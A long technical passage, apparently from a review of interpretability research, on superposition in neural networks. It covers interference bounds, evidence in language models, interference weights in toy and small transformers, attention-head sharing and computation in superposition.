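Here κ is the fourth moment of x_i, the average of x_i⁴. As in the linear toy model, the first sum is the error from representing features at the wrong strength and the second is interference. A larger κ increases the loss from ignoring features relative to the loss from interference.

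Sharing lowers the loss only if a feature's fourth moment, κ, is greater than 3, the value for a normal distribution. Sparse features have a high fourth moment because a feature that is rarely active must take large values when it is active to have a variance of one. If the active values are uniformly distributed around zero and the feature is active with probability p, then κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 60%.

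Above that threshold, there is a cutoff importance λ, which depends on the budget and the other features. Features with v_i above λ get a dimension each, those below 2λ/(κ − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. The top of this shared range is only 1.3 times the bottom at p = 50%, but 8.5 times at p = 10%. These ratios are similar to the 1.5 and 17.5 in the two-feature example, even though the two networks have different tasks and activation functions.

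Other details differ between models. Scherlis and colleagues found that shared features in their network formed one large overlapping group instead of many small shapes. They also trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with six features and three dimensions, and found that the model sometimes put a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The broad division into ignored, shared and separate features thus seems more reliable than any rule about where the boundaries lie.

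### How much features interfere

If d features have directions of length one in m dimensions, their total squared overlap has a lower limit:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ d(d − m)/m

The proof uses the matrix WᵀW, which contains all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all squared entries. This sum is at least d²/m, and it reaches that minimum when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution, d, gives the bound.

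Five feature directions arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane have d = 5 and m = 2, so the bound is 7.5. Each direction is at 72° to two others, with squared dot products of about 0.095, and at 144° to the other two, with squared dot products of about 0.655. These add up to 1.5 per feature and 7.5 in total, which equals the bound, so no other arrangement has less total overlap.

When features greatly outnumber the m dimensions, the bound on average squared overlap is about 1/m per pair. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, a typical overlap is about 0.036. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so careful placement can barely reduce the total squared overlap. Training can still affect which features overlap, and it can make overlaps negative so that the ReLU removes the resulting interference.

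Overlap causes errors only if other features are active. Suppose k other features are active with strength 1 and have random directions. Their contributions to a reading are independent, with a variance of about 1/m each, so the typical noise is

√(k/m)

With k features active in m dimensions, the noise is √(k/m), which is about 0.11 for k = 10 and m = 768. If each of the d features is active with probability p, then k is about pd, and the noise is about √(pd/m). A network could have 100 features per dimension and noise of only 0.1 if each feature were active on one token in 10,000.

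A layer with many features has many chances of a false reading, even when the noise is only 0.11 against a signal of 1. If 10 of 100,000 features are active, a normal approximation gives about 0.6 inactive features per input that read above 0.5. Doubling the number of active features to 20 raises this to about 97, which can make a usable code unreliable.

Interference also makes a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a large error. If the reading of one feature is slightly affected by many others, an attacker can change each of those a little and shift the reading a lot. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, since other good explanations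 don't involve superposition.

The toy model stores and reads each feature along the same direction, but a transformer learns separate weights for writing and reading. If a later layer reads feature i along direction r_i, the interference from feature j is (r_i·w_j) x_j. Two overlapping features in a plane need not interfere, because the layer can read each one along a direction at right angles to the other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy".

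Choosing reading directions separately from writing directions cannot remove all interference when features outnumber dimensions. For the pentagon, Shi and colleagues' formulas give a linear reading error of 7.5 (in units of the feature variance) if the network reads and writes along the same unit-length directions. Choosing the best reading directions lowers the error to 3, the same as storing two features exactly and ignoring the other three. The network needs a nonlinearity and sparse features to get the error below 3.

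### Many active features at once

Even a nonlinear reader can fail when too many features are active. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU recovers all three values exactly. If two are active with strength t, the readings for those two are t/2. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel and h is zero. An input with no active features also gives h = 0, so no later layer can distinguish the two inputs.

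Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature with error below a tolerance ε, on every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1. A width proportional to k² log d is sufficient, where d is the number of features. At that width, random feature directions can all have pairwise overlaps smaller than ε/k, so k active features contribute at most ε of interference.

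Their lower limit is nearly the same, at about (k²/log k) log(d/k), and applies even if the network writes and reads along different directions. If the layer is narrower than this, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which reading one picks up more than ε/k of the other. Counting these pairs shows that reading some feature must pick up more than ε/k of each of 2k others. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and if those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

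The required width m grows almost with the square of the number of active features k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with m. However, if each feature has a fixed probability p of being active, adding features also raises k. Elhage and colleagues argued from this that the number of features can grow only in proportion to m, with a limit of 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension, up to a constant factor. At p = 0.1%, that expression is about 145.

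Garg and colleagues also proved that a bias and a ReLU don't change the near-quadratic limit, because they can't reverse the order of two readings. If some input without a feature gives a higher reading than some input with it, no bias or increasing function can separate the two. The ReLU made sharing worthwhile in the two-feature example because it removes errors on common inputs. This lowers the average loss but leaves the worst combinations unresolved.

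More powerful decoders can work with a smaller width. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width proportional to k log(d/k) is enough for exact recovery. To achieve this, the decoder must search for the sparsest set of features that could have produced h, for example by solving an optimisation problem. A single layer of neurons cannot do this, though several layers might approximate it.

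A linear reader can also work with less width if it doesn't have to handle every combination of active features. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that, for random directions and any one set of k active features, a width proportional to k log d suffices with high probability. To keep errors below 0.5 for 100,000 features with 10 active, Vompa's bound requires about 1,300 dimensions at 99% probability, whereas Garg and colleagues' construction needs about 22,000 to cover every combination. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, Vompa found that failure rates came close to a normal approximation as failures became rare.

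Language models are probably closer to Vompa's setting, because training minimises an average loss. A combination of features that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to that loss, even if the network reads it badly. The near-quadratic limit therefore constrains what weights can express if every combination must work, but training doesn't require this. A trained model would be most exposed to interference on unusual combinations, such as a reference to Christmas in July.

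### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Polysemanticity often occurs with superposition, but neither implies the other. For example, suppose two neurons represent two features with values x₁ and x₂, with one feature along each neuron's axis. If we rotate both feature directions by 45°, the neurons hold (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so both are polysemantic. The features are still not in superposition, because their directions remain at right angles and the next layer can recover both exactly by adding and subtracting.

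Superposition is distinct from polysemanticity. The residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, but its coordinates have no special role, so it means little to ask whether one of them is polysemantic. Random initial weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in layers with enough room to separate every feature.

Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of directions instead of neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition excludes cases where the directions are too crowded for the decoder to recover the features. Just two features in a wide layer can meet both conditions, so showing that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions also requires counting them.

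### Evidence in language models

Most of the evidence for superposition in language models is indirect, because researchers have to find the features first. In the toy models, they know the features because they generated them.

Polysemantic neurons are the oldest evidence of superposition. In a version of the toy model with neurons in its middle layer, Elhage and colleagues found some with a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several others. Neurons in language models often look similar, with a clear theme in their strongest activations and a mixture in their weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues considered the resemblance suggestive. But since a rotation can make any neuron polysemantic, this pattern alone doesn't show that features outnumber dimensions.

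Token embeddings are more direct evidence. GPT-2 small's vocabulary is far larger than the width of its residual stream, but a nonlinear decoder can identify every token if all the embedding vectors are different. This is an easy case because only one token is present at each position, so features never interfere with each other. It is harder to tell whether later layers store thousands of features that can be active together.

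A convincing test of superposition would have to decode more features than the layer has dimensions, which means at least 769 in GPT-2 small. The features would also have to vary independently. Otherwise the count would be easy to inflate, because if "plural" and "French" can each be decoded linearly, so can any weighted sum of the two. Researchers would have to fix one decoder in advance and test it on new text.

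The result of such a test depends on the decoder. When two features share a dimension in opposite directions, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. For features that are either 0 or 1, Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is the probability that a feature is 1. This is about 99% at p = 1%. A linear probe (a linear decoder trained to detect one named property) could therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores and uses well.

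Naming hundreds of features by hand is laborious, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, but researchers choose its size, so it doesn't measure how many features exist. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Vompa points out that the usual autoencoders read features in one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity, while a transformer could use several layers, so the autoencoders may miss some features.

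Even a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may not contain the features the network uses, because different dictionaries can fit the same data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which this ambiguity largely disappears. If each activation vector is an exact sum of a few dictionary directions and every combination of features occurs, any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some input. If researchers could shrink a dictionary and need only a few more features per input, they would have reason to doubt that the original dictionary met these conditions. However, real activations are noisy, and many combinations of features never occur in text.

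A readable feature may also play no part in the model's predictions. To test whether it does, researchers can remove or strengthen the feature and check whether the output changes as expected. Shi and colleagues place such interventions near the top of a six-level scale of evidence, above reading a feature or identifying its direction. To reach the highest level, an account of the features must predict the results of interventions that researchers did not use to develop it.

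It is also unclear what counts as a single feature. Shi and colleagues cite studies showing that language models represent some concepts in several dimensions and some quantities along curved surfaces. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, they could count as one two-dimensional feature or as seven overlapping directions in a plane, and only the second is an example of superposition.

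## Interference between circuits in the weights

Overlapping features also create unwanted connections between circuits. Suppose an early circuit writes a feature along direction w, and a later circuit reads the residual stream along direction r for an unrelated purpose. The virtual weight between them is the dot product r·w, which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Otherwise, the later circuit responds to the feature whenever the feature is active.

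### Accidental connections

In a made-up example, a stream with two dimensions carries three features, which are active when the text is a recipe, is about chemistry or is about tennis. A later circuit that raises the logit of "grams" should respond to the recipe feature with weight 1, the chemistry feature with weight 0.5 and the tennis feature with weight 0.

| Feature | Direction | Intended weight | Weight if r = (1, 0.5) | Weight if r = (0.7, 0.1) |
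|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Chemistry | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tennis | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the reading direction (1, 0.5) gives both intended weights exactly. But it also gives tennis a weight of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so a tennis report promotes "grams" as strongly as a recipe does. Someone who saw only the three virtual weights could not tell which one was unintended.

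Accidental weights are smaller in a wider stream, but there are more of them. Random directions in GPT-2 small's stream typically overlap by about 0.036. But if a circuit reads one feature with weight 1, its largest accidental weight among 100,000 features would be about 0.16, larger than a real connection of 0.1. If it reads ten features with weight 1, the largest would be about 0.5.

Connections can also disturb one another inside a weight matrix. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) introduced the term weight superposition for this. Suppose a matrix W connects early features with directions w_j to later features with directions r_i, all of length one. The simplest way to connect feature j to feature i with strength c is to add c r_i w_jᵀ to W. This also changes the virtual weight from any other early feature k to any other later feature l, by

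c (r_l·r_i)(w_j·w_k)

The interference between two connections is therefore the product of two overlaps, one between their sources and one between their targets. If both overlaps are 0.036, the product is about 0.001. But if a 768 × 768 matrix stores 10,000 random connections of strength 1 in this way, the interference adds up to typical accidental weights of 0.13. With a million connections, which is more than the number of entries in the matrix, the typical accidental weights reach 1.3 and are larger than the intended ones.

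Adding up connections only approximates what training does. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes two features that share one dimension in opposite directions and must both double in size. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding one connection for each feature would produce a weight of 4. Connections can thus share a parameter without conflict, and it may be impossible to split a trained matrix into a sum of separate mechanisms.

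### Why training keeps harmful weights

In the "grams" example, training can't delete the tennis connection, because no parameter controls only that connection. Training can only change r, which also changes the other two connections, or the tennis direction, which affects every other circuit that reads it.

Suppose the feature directions are fixed, exactly one feature is active at a time with strength 1, and all three are equally common. With r = (1, 0.5), the squared errors for the three features add up to 1. Removing the tennis connection would require r to be at right angles to the tennis direction. The best such r is (0.4, −0.3), but its total error is also 1, because the recipe weight is now too small and the chemistry weight has the wrong sign. The total error is lowest at r = (0.7, 0.1), where it is 0.5. The accidental tennis weight is then 0.5, and the chemistry weight is 0.1 instead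 of the correct 0.5.

The tennis weight is harmful even though r is optimal. If we could set it to zero and leave the other two virtual weights alone, the error would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. No reading direction achieves this. In general, if U_ij is the virtual weight from feature j to circuit i, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂r_i = Σ_j (∂L/∂U_ij) w_j

Gradient descent stops adjusting r_i when this sum is zero, even if the individual terms are not. In the example, the loss would fall if the recipe and chemistry weights rose or the tennis weight fell, and at r = (0.7, 0.1) the three terms cancel.

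Training reduces an accidental weight more when the weight does harm more often. If tennis is q times as common as each of the other two subjects, the best reading direction gives it a weight of 1/(1 + q). Tennis keeps a weight of 0.99 if it is a hundredth as common as each of them. The weight drops to 0.09 if tennis is ten times as common, but the chemistry connection then has the wrong sign. The largest accidental weights can therefore come from features that rarely appear where they would do harm.

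### Interference weights in toy models

Olah and colleagues looked for such weights in networks whose intended connections they knew. They began with the toy model of superposition from 2022 and treated it as a set of simple circuits that each copy one feature to the output. The intended connections are the diagonal entries of WᵀW, and the off-diagonal entries are candidates for interference. Their network had 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random seeds. The intended weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy did not predict those in the other.

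In this network, a researcher could find the intended weights by their size. Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer language model suggested that real networks are harder, since a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had intended and apparently accidental weights of similar size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues gave a second network a more complicated task:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

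Here x contains 128 features, each active 30% of the time, and every entry of v is −0.1. The matrix A connects features only within eight groups of 16, and about 90% of the entries within those groups are zero, so only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are intended. The network had to pass all 128 features through 16 dimensions, and its intended and accidental weights overlapped in size.

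The researchers did not find a version of this task that kept all the properties they wanted until training converged. They call the note very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of its claims. The "grams" example shows that large accidental weights can remain at an optimum, but the toy networks may have had more of them than a fully trained network would.

Olah and colleagues compare two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weight and an ideal weight, roughly the one the network would have if every feature had its own dimension. Under the second, a weight counts as interference if removing it does not raise the loss. At r = (0.7, 0.1), all three connections contain interference under the first definition, including recipe and chemistry, whose weights are 0.3 and 0.4 too low. Only the tennis weight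 counts as interference under the second. The second definition is easier to apply to a language model, where nobody knows the ideal weights, but it requires a separate test of every virtual weight.

That takes too much compute in a large model, so they tried measures that need less, including a weight's size, its average contribution, and how often its source and target were active together. The measures looked much more promising when scored by how much of the useful effect on the loss they captured than by how many useful weights they found.

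Better methods of finding the useful weights now exist, at least for the toy model. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the second network and learned a score for each virtual weight. At each step, their method picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring weights, mostly switches off the rest, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This method and a gradient-based one far outperformed the earlier measures and came close to the ranking from removing weights one at a time. Keeping only the weights with the highest learned scores could bring the loss below that of the complete network, so the discarded weights had been raising the loss together as well as individually. However, Arora and colleagues could reliably reproduce the original behaviour only by freezing the matrix that compresses the features, so their network, unlike an ordinary one,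 could not move its features apart.

### A harmful weight in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) showed that a particular weight in a trained transformer was interference by measuring the weight's effect on the loss. As far as they know, no one had done this before. Their transformer has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices. They trained it without weight decay on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code from Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection.

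To avoid polysemantic neurons, they replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate the MLP's output using a few active features at a time. They then wrote out every virtual weight between input tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits, including those that pass through attention heads. This turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights. They also added a correction term for the transcoder's errors, so the expanded model produced the same outputs as the original.

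They measured two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, it is

½ w² × average of s² p_j(1 − p_j)

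where p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. A large weight can be ineffective if its target is always very unlikely when its source is active.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a single prediction, removing the same weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^{−sw})) + sw (if j is the correct token)

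Turner and colleagues illustrate both measures with the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model must finish by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The last term of the formula is therefore always zero, and the logarithm is negative because the weight is positive. This means the weight worsens every prediction it affects on the training data.

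The formula also explains why such a weight can survive training. Removing it can lower the loss by at most −log(1 − p_j), which is close to p_j when p_j is small. If other paths hold "utions" to a probability of 0.1%, the possible gain is about 0.001 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and only on the rare tokens that are "IN". The slope of the loss with respect to the "utions" logit is also p_j, so the gradient that would correct the weight is small too. The 16.8 million direct token-to-token connections also come from two matrices with only 2.1 million entries, so they can't all be set independently. The vector for "IN" must also promote likely continuations such as "T" and "E", and the output vector for "utions" must also promote it after the fragments it does follow.

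When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as either.

The size of a weight was sometimes a good guide to whether it helped. A transcoder feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights were very helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these were ineffective or harmful. Across the model, there were helpful and harmful weights of all sizes.

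Large weights can also cancel one another. One feature was active on newlines in blocks of code, but its largest positive weights came from token positions. An attention path carried nearly the opposite position signal, so the two together added little more than a constant. The weights that affected the feature more were mostly negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which kept it from activating on those tokens. A researcher who followed the largest weights would have concluded that the feature depended on position, which hardly mattered.

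Turner and colleagues compared the two measures across the model using a sample of 1,111 weights. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, moderately effective weights were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

They then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The test loss before pruning was 3.38 nats. Removing 45% of the virtual weights raised it by only 0.0001, removing 70% by 0.011, and removing 85% by 0.07. Performance was much worse when they kept only 1%, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer.

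Many of the weights that remain seem to be useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect and the other 40% or so were harmful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful effects added up to about 13 times the harmful ones. Scaled up to all 331 million virtual weights, the harm comes to roughly 0.5 nats per token. This is probably too high, because the same calculation gives 6.1 nats of help, while the model beats random guessing by only 4.9 nats. The effects of individual weights therefore don't simply add up.

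Nobody could recover that loss by editing the transformer, since removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any change in the transformer's actual parameters. Turner and colleagues also doubt that ranking the virtual weights better would leave a model simple enough to read, and they think researchers need a different set of features.

The study covers one tiny model that was still improving when training stopped. Measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much computation, even for a model this small. In a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's interpretability team found many virtual weights whose source and target were never active together across millions of tokens. The team had no further evidence that these weights were interference.

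### Other explanations for harmful weights

The training data make it unlikely that the connection from "IN" to "utions" has an undetected use. The direct path acts only when "IN" is the current token, and "utions" never came next in that data. Any probability "utions" gains must come from the other tokens, including the correct one. The weight could still help on different text, but few English words have a capital "IN" followed by a lower-case "utions".

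The argument is weaker for connections whose target is sometimes correct. A weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and one that is slightly harmful on average might be important in a rare context. A weight's average effect reflects the training objective, so a researcher studying a particular behaviour would need to measure the weight's effect on text where that behaviour occurs.

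Overlap can also be useful. *Circuits Updates* had already noted that weights can interfere constructively, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes arrangements in which correlated features overlap so that each strengthens the other's signal. For example, if "January" and "February" have similar directions, training a circuit to connect "January" with "snow" will also connect "February" with "snow". The February connection exists only because of overlap, but it is correct, so it should not be called an interference weight, and the loss test would rightly exclude it.

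The wrong choice of features could also make a network look full of interference. If a transcoder feature combines two unrelated properties, some of its connections will make no sense under the label a researcher gives it. The "utions" example avoids this problem, because the tokens at both ends of the connection are the model's actual inputs and outputs.

However, even an exact list of tokens may be a poor way to describe what the model learned. If the model has a general rule that word fragments make word endings more likely, writing out that rule token by token would include the connection from "IN" to "utions" among thousands of helpful ones. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts interfere because they are related. The "utions" weight could be structural in this sense, which would make it an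 overgeneralisation rather than noise. It would still be harmful, and the narrow stream would still help explain why the model could not make an exception for one pair of tokens.

Training several copies of the model could help separate these possibilities. A general rule should produce the same harmful connection in most copies, while accidental overlap should produce different ones, as it did in the toy networks. Another test would be to train each virtual weight as its own parameter and see whether the harmful one disappears. Olah and colleagues warn that this is difficult because, with so much extra capacity, the model might learn connections that it never had in its compressed form, or change what its features mean.

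The weight might also be left over from early in training. Random starting weights already contain accidental connections, and the model had not finished learning. Training the model for much longer and checking whether the "utions" weight shrinks would show whether it is part of a lasting compromise, like the tennis connection, or something gradient descent had not yet removed.

### Sharing attention heads

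An attentional feature is a rule for which tokens should attend to which others and what information should move between them. A layer with a dozen attention heads may need to move many more than a dozen kinds of information, so researchers have asked whether attentional features are also in superposition, with several sharing a head and each spread over more than one head.

The researchers who reported the first example later decided that it was not quite attention-head superposition, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes. In the example, from *Circuits Updates*, small transformers had to learn several patterns like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which a single head mixes up. The networks spread each pattern over at least two heads. But two heads could solve the task exactly, with one copying information and the other cancelling it where it was wrong.

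In a related toy task, called OV-coherent, what a head should move depends on a second token that it isn't attending to. The network sees two signal tokens, each from 1 to 4, and must output a token that depends on the pair. A trained network with two heads solved this perfectly. The first head attended to 2 if it was present, and otherwise to 3, 4 or 1, in that order. The second preferred 1, then 4, 3 and 2. When the signals were 3 and 4, the first head attended to the 3, which it did only when there was no 2, so it promoted the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attended to the 4 and promoted the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 was the only one that both heads promoted.

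This shows that heads can share a computation in a way that looks confusing if researchers study each head separately. One head with at least four dimensions could have solved the task, so the result isn't evidence that the network had run out of heads.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a closer match to the toy model of superposition. The researchers defined five attentional features, each with its own attention pattern A_i and output-value matrix V_i, and trained a network to fit them into two heads. A matrix M with two rows and five columns mixed the five patterns into two, and also mixed the five output-value matrices into two. Multiplying this out, the two heads together apply every pattern A_i with every matrix V_j, at strength

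(MᵀM)_ij

The diagonal entries apply each pattern with its own matrix. The off-diagonal entries are interference, in which the network attends to the right place for one feature but moves the information meant for another. MᵀM plays the same role as WᵀW in the original toy model, and a ReLU again reduces the interference in the output. The five features formed a geometry much like the shapes found in that model. Superposition depended on sparse output-value matrices, and the researchers tended not to see it with dense ones. A real head is also less flexible than this model, because it computes its attention pattern with a softmax and cannot simply add other patterns together.

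Attention heads shared tasks in a similar way when they had to compute their own patterns. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a transformer learned to solve several regression problems from examples in its prompt. With two heads per problem, each problem got its own pair, one with positive weights and one with negative weights. With three heads for two problems, both problems shared the third head, which had negative weights for the first and positive weights for the second. The researchers knew the tasks and could vary the number of heads, so this is good evidence that a shortage of heads can cause sharing.

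In language models, researchers have to infer the attentional features. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a feature for being inside a question that starts with "Which". Three heads in one layer each contributed substantially to it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B with thousands of very small heads, only a few of which are active on any token. About 25% of the learned attention units were spread over several of the original heads. One unit, which predicts "you" when an earlier passage repeats, was split almost equally between two induction heads.

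Spreading alone is weak evidence for superposition, because two heads might be backups for each other, or a network might divide a task between them even though one had room for it. Stronger evidence would be that the heads' apparent imperfections depend on each other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives some preliminary evidence of this. In its transformer, the second-layer heads gave the correct token only about 80% of their attention on average. Sharpening one head's attention while the others stayed active often made the model worse, which suggests that the heads had learned to compensate for one another's errors.

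Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues made the most direct comparison in a larger model, in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer, with 100,000 features that could each use any combination of the original heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. Some loss of performance was likely because the restricted version has less freedom, but Jermyn and colleagues considered the gap large enough for a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. They also found that a sparse autoencoder trained on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones, so some attentional features may be spread across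 layers as well as heads.

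## How much computation fits, and whether training finds it

Storing features in superposition only requires keeping them distinguishable, but computing new features from them also requires weights that determine which features to combine and where each result goes. For example, if a layer stores one feature for French text and another for cooking, a later layer could compute their AND, their OR or neither, depending on its weights. Errors also matter more in computation, because interference in the inputs can produce wrong results that later layers build on.

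Computation in superposition means computing more new features than there are neurons by sharing neurons among them. Elhage and colleagues found a small example in 2022, when they trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Computing each absolute value separately would use two ReLU neurons, one for each sign. Shi and colleagues describe how the network shared its neurons when the features were sparse. A feature could excite an unrelated output through one neuron, but a second neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU then set it to zero, removing the error.

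### Pairwise ANDs with shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed weights by hand to see how far this sharing can go. In their main task, the inputs are d features that are each 0 or 1, with at most k of them equal to 1 at a time. The network must compute the AND of every pair. A single neuron can compute one AND, since

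ReLU(a + b − 1)

is 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. But with one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would require 499,500 neurons.

The shared design connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron is active when at least two of its inputs are active. A later layer reads a AND b by averaging the outputs of all neurons connected to both a and b.

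Suppose each input has a 10% chance of connecting to each of 2,000 neurons. Each input then connects to about 200 neurons, any two inputs share about 20, and any three share about 2. The table shows three inputs, a, b and c, when all the others are 0.

| Active inputs | Reading of a AND b | Reading of a AND c | Reading of b AND c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a, b and c | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

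When only a and b are active, all 20 of the neurons they share output 1, so the reading of a AND b is correct. But two of those neurons are also connected to c, which puts them among the 20 that a and c share, so the reading of a AND c is 2/20 = 0.1 instead of 0. When all three inputs are active, the two neurons connected to all of them output 2, and each reading is (18 + 2 × 2)/20 = 1.1 instead of 1.

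The error from one extra active input equals the connection probability, q. If each pair shares r neurons in a layer of m, then q = √(r/m), so for a fixed r, a wider layer has smaller errors. The typical error depends on how many inputs are active, but not on the total number of inputs. When a is one of k active inputs and b is inactive, the reading of a AND b averages (k − 1)q, which is 0.5 in the example when six inputs are active.

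Random connections also leave some unlucky pairs. With 1,000 inputs, two of them active, roughly one in 20,000 of the false ANDs that involve an active input would read 0.5 or more. Hänni and colleagues wanted a bound on the error that holds for every pair and every allowed input. For a fixed k, they prove that a width proportional to

log⁸ d / ε²

is enough, where ε is the largest error allowed. This grows very slowly with d, but it starts out enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million inputs. If the constant in the formula were 1 and ε were 0.1, the shared design would need more neurons than the 500 billion of the one-neuron-per-pair design. The theorem therefore describes how the required width scales, and says little about practical layer sizes.

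In a transformer, the inputs would themselves be in superposition. Each neuron would read about qd inputs from a stream of m dimensions, with interference of about 1/√m in each reading. Those errors would add up to about √(qd/m). Since q is roughly 1/√m, the neurons become unreliable once d approaches m^1.5, so d inputs need a width of about d^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues' paper gives this figure in its abstract, though one of its theorems gives a smaller one, about √d, for suitably chosen input directions. Both figures ignore logarithmic factors and are far below the number of ANDs, about d²/2.

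### Keeping errors from growing

If several such layers follow one another, the errors from each layer become interference in the next. Later layers can compute reliably with a feature only if there is a gap between its "on" and "off" values. Hänni and colleagues show that it isn't enough for a threshold to separate the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. For example, if the inputs are points in a square, a threshold on one coordinate perfectly reads whether a point is in the right half, and a threshold on the other reads whether it is in the top half. But points on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and the output of an MLP layer can only change gradually, so no such layer can make the AND of these two features readable with a threshold.

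A correction layer restores this gap. It uses the function

3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

which is 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3. A reading of 0.1 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1. Correcting each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, so the correction has to happen in superposition as well. The layer gives each feature a random set of units, each made of a few ReLU neurons, and a random sign on each unit. It adds up the signed patterns of the features it reads and rounds every unit to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

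This fails if the small errors at one unit add up to more than 1/3, or if three or more active features push the same unit beyond 2 or −2. The random signs make errors more likely to cancel. ReLU outputs are never negative, so without random signs the patterns for different features would tend to overlap positively and their errors would accumulate.

A network of width m can run a sparse logical circuit with about m^1.5 features per step, again ignoring logarithmic factors, by alternating AND layers with correction layers. For a width of 768, m^1.5 is about 21,000. Each step of the circuit takes two layers, and the number of steps can be very large. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

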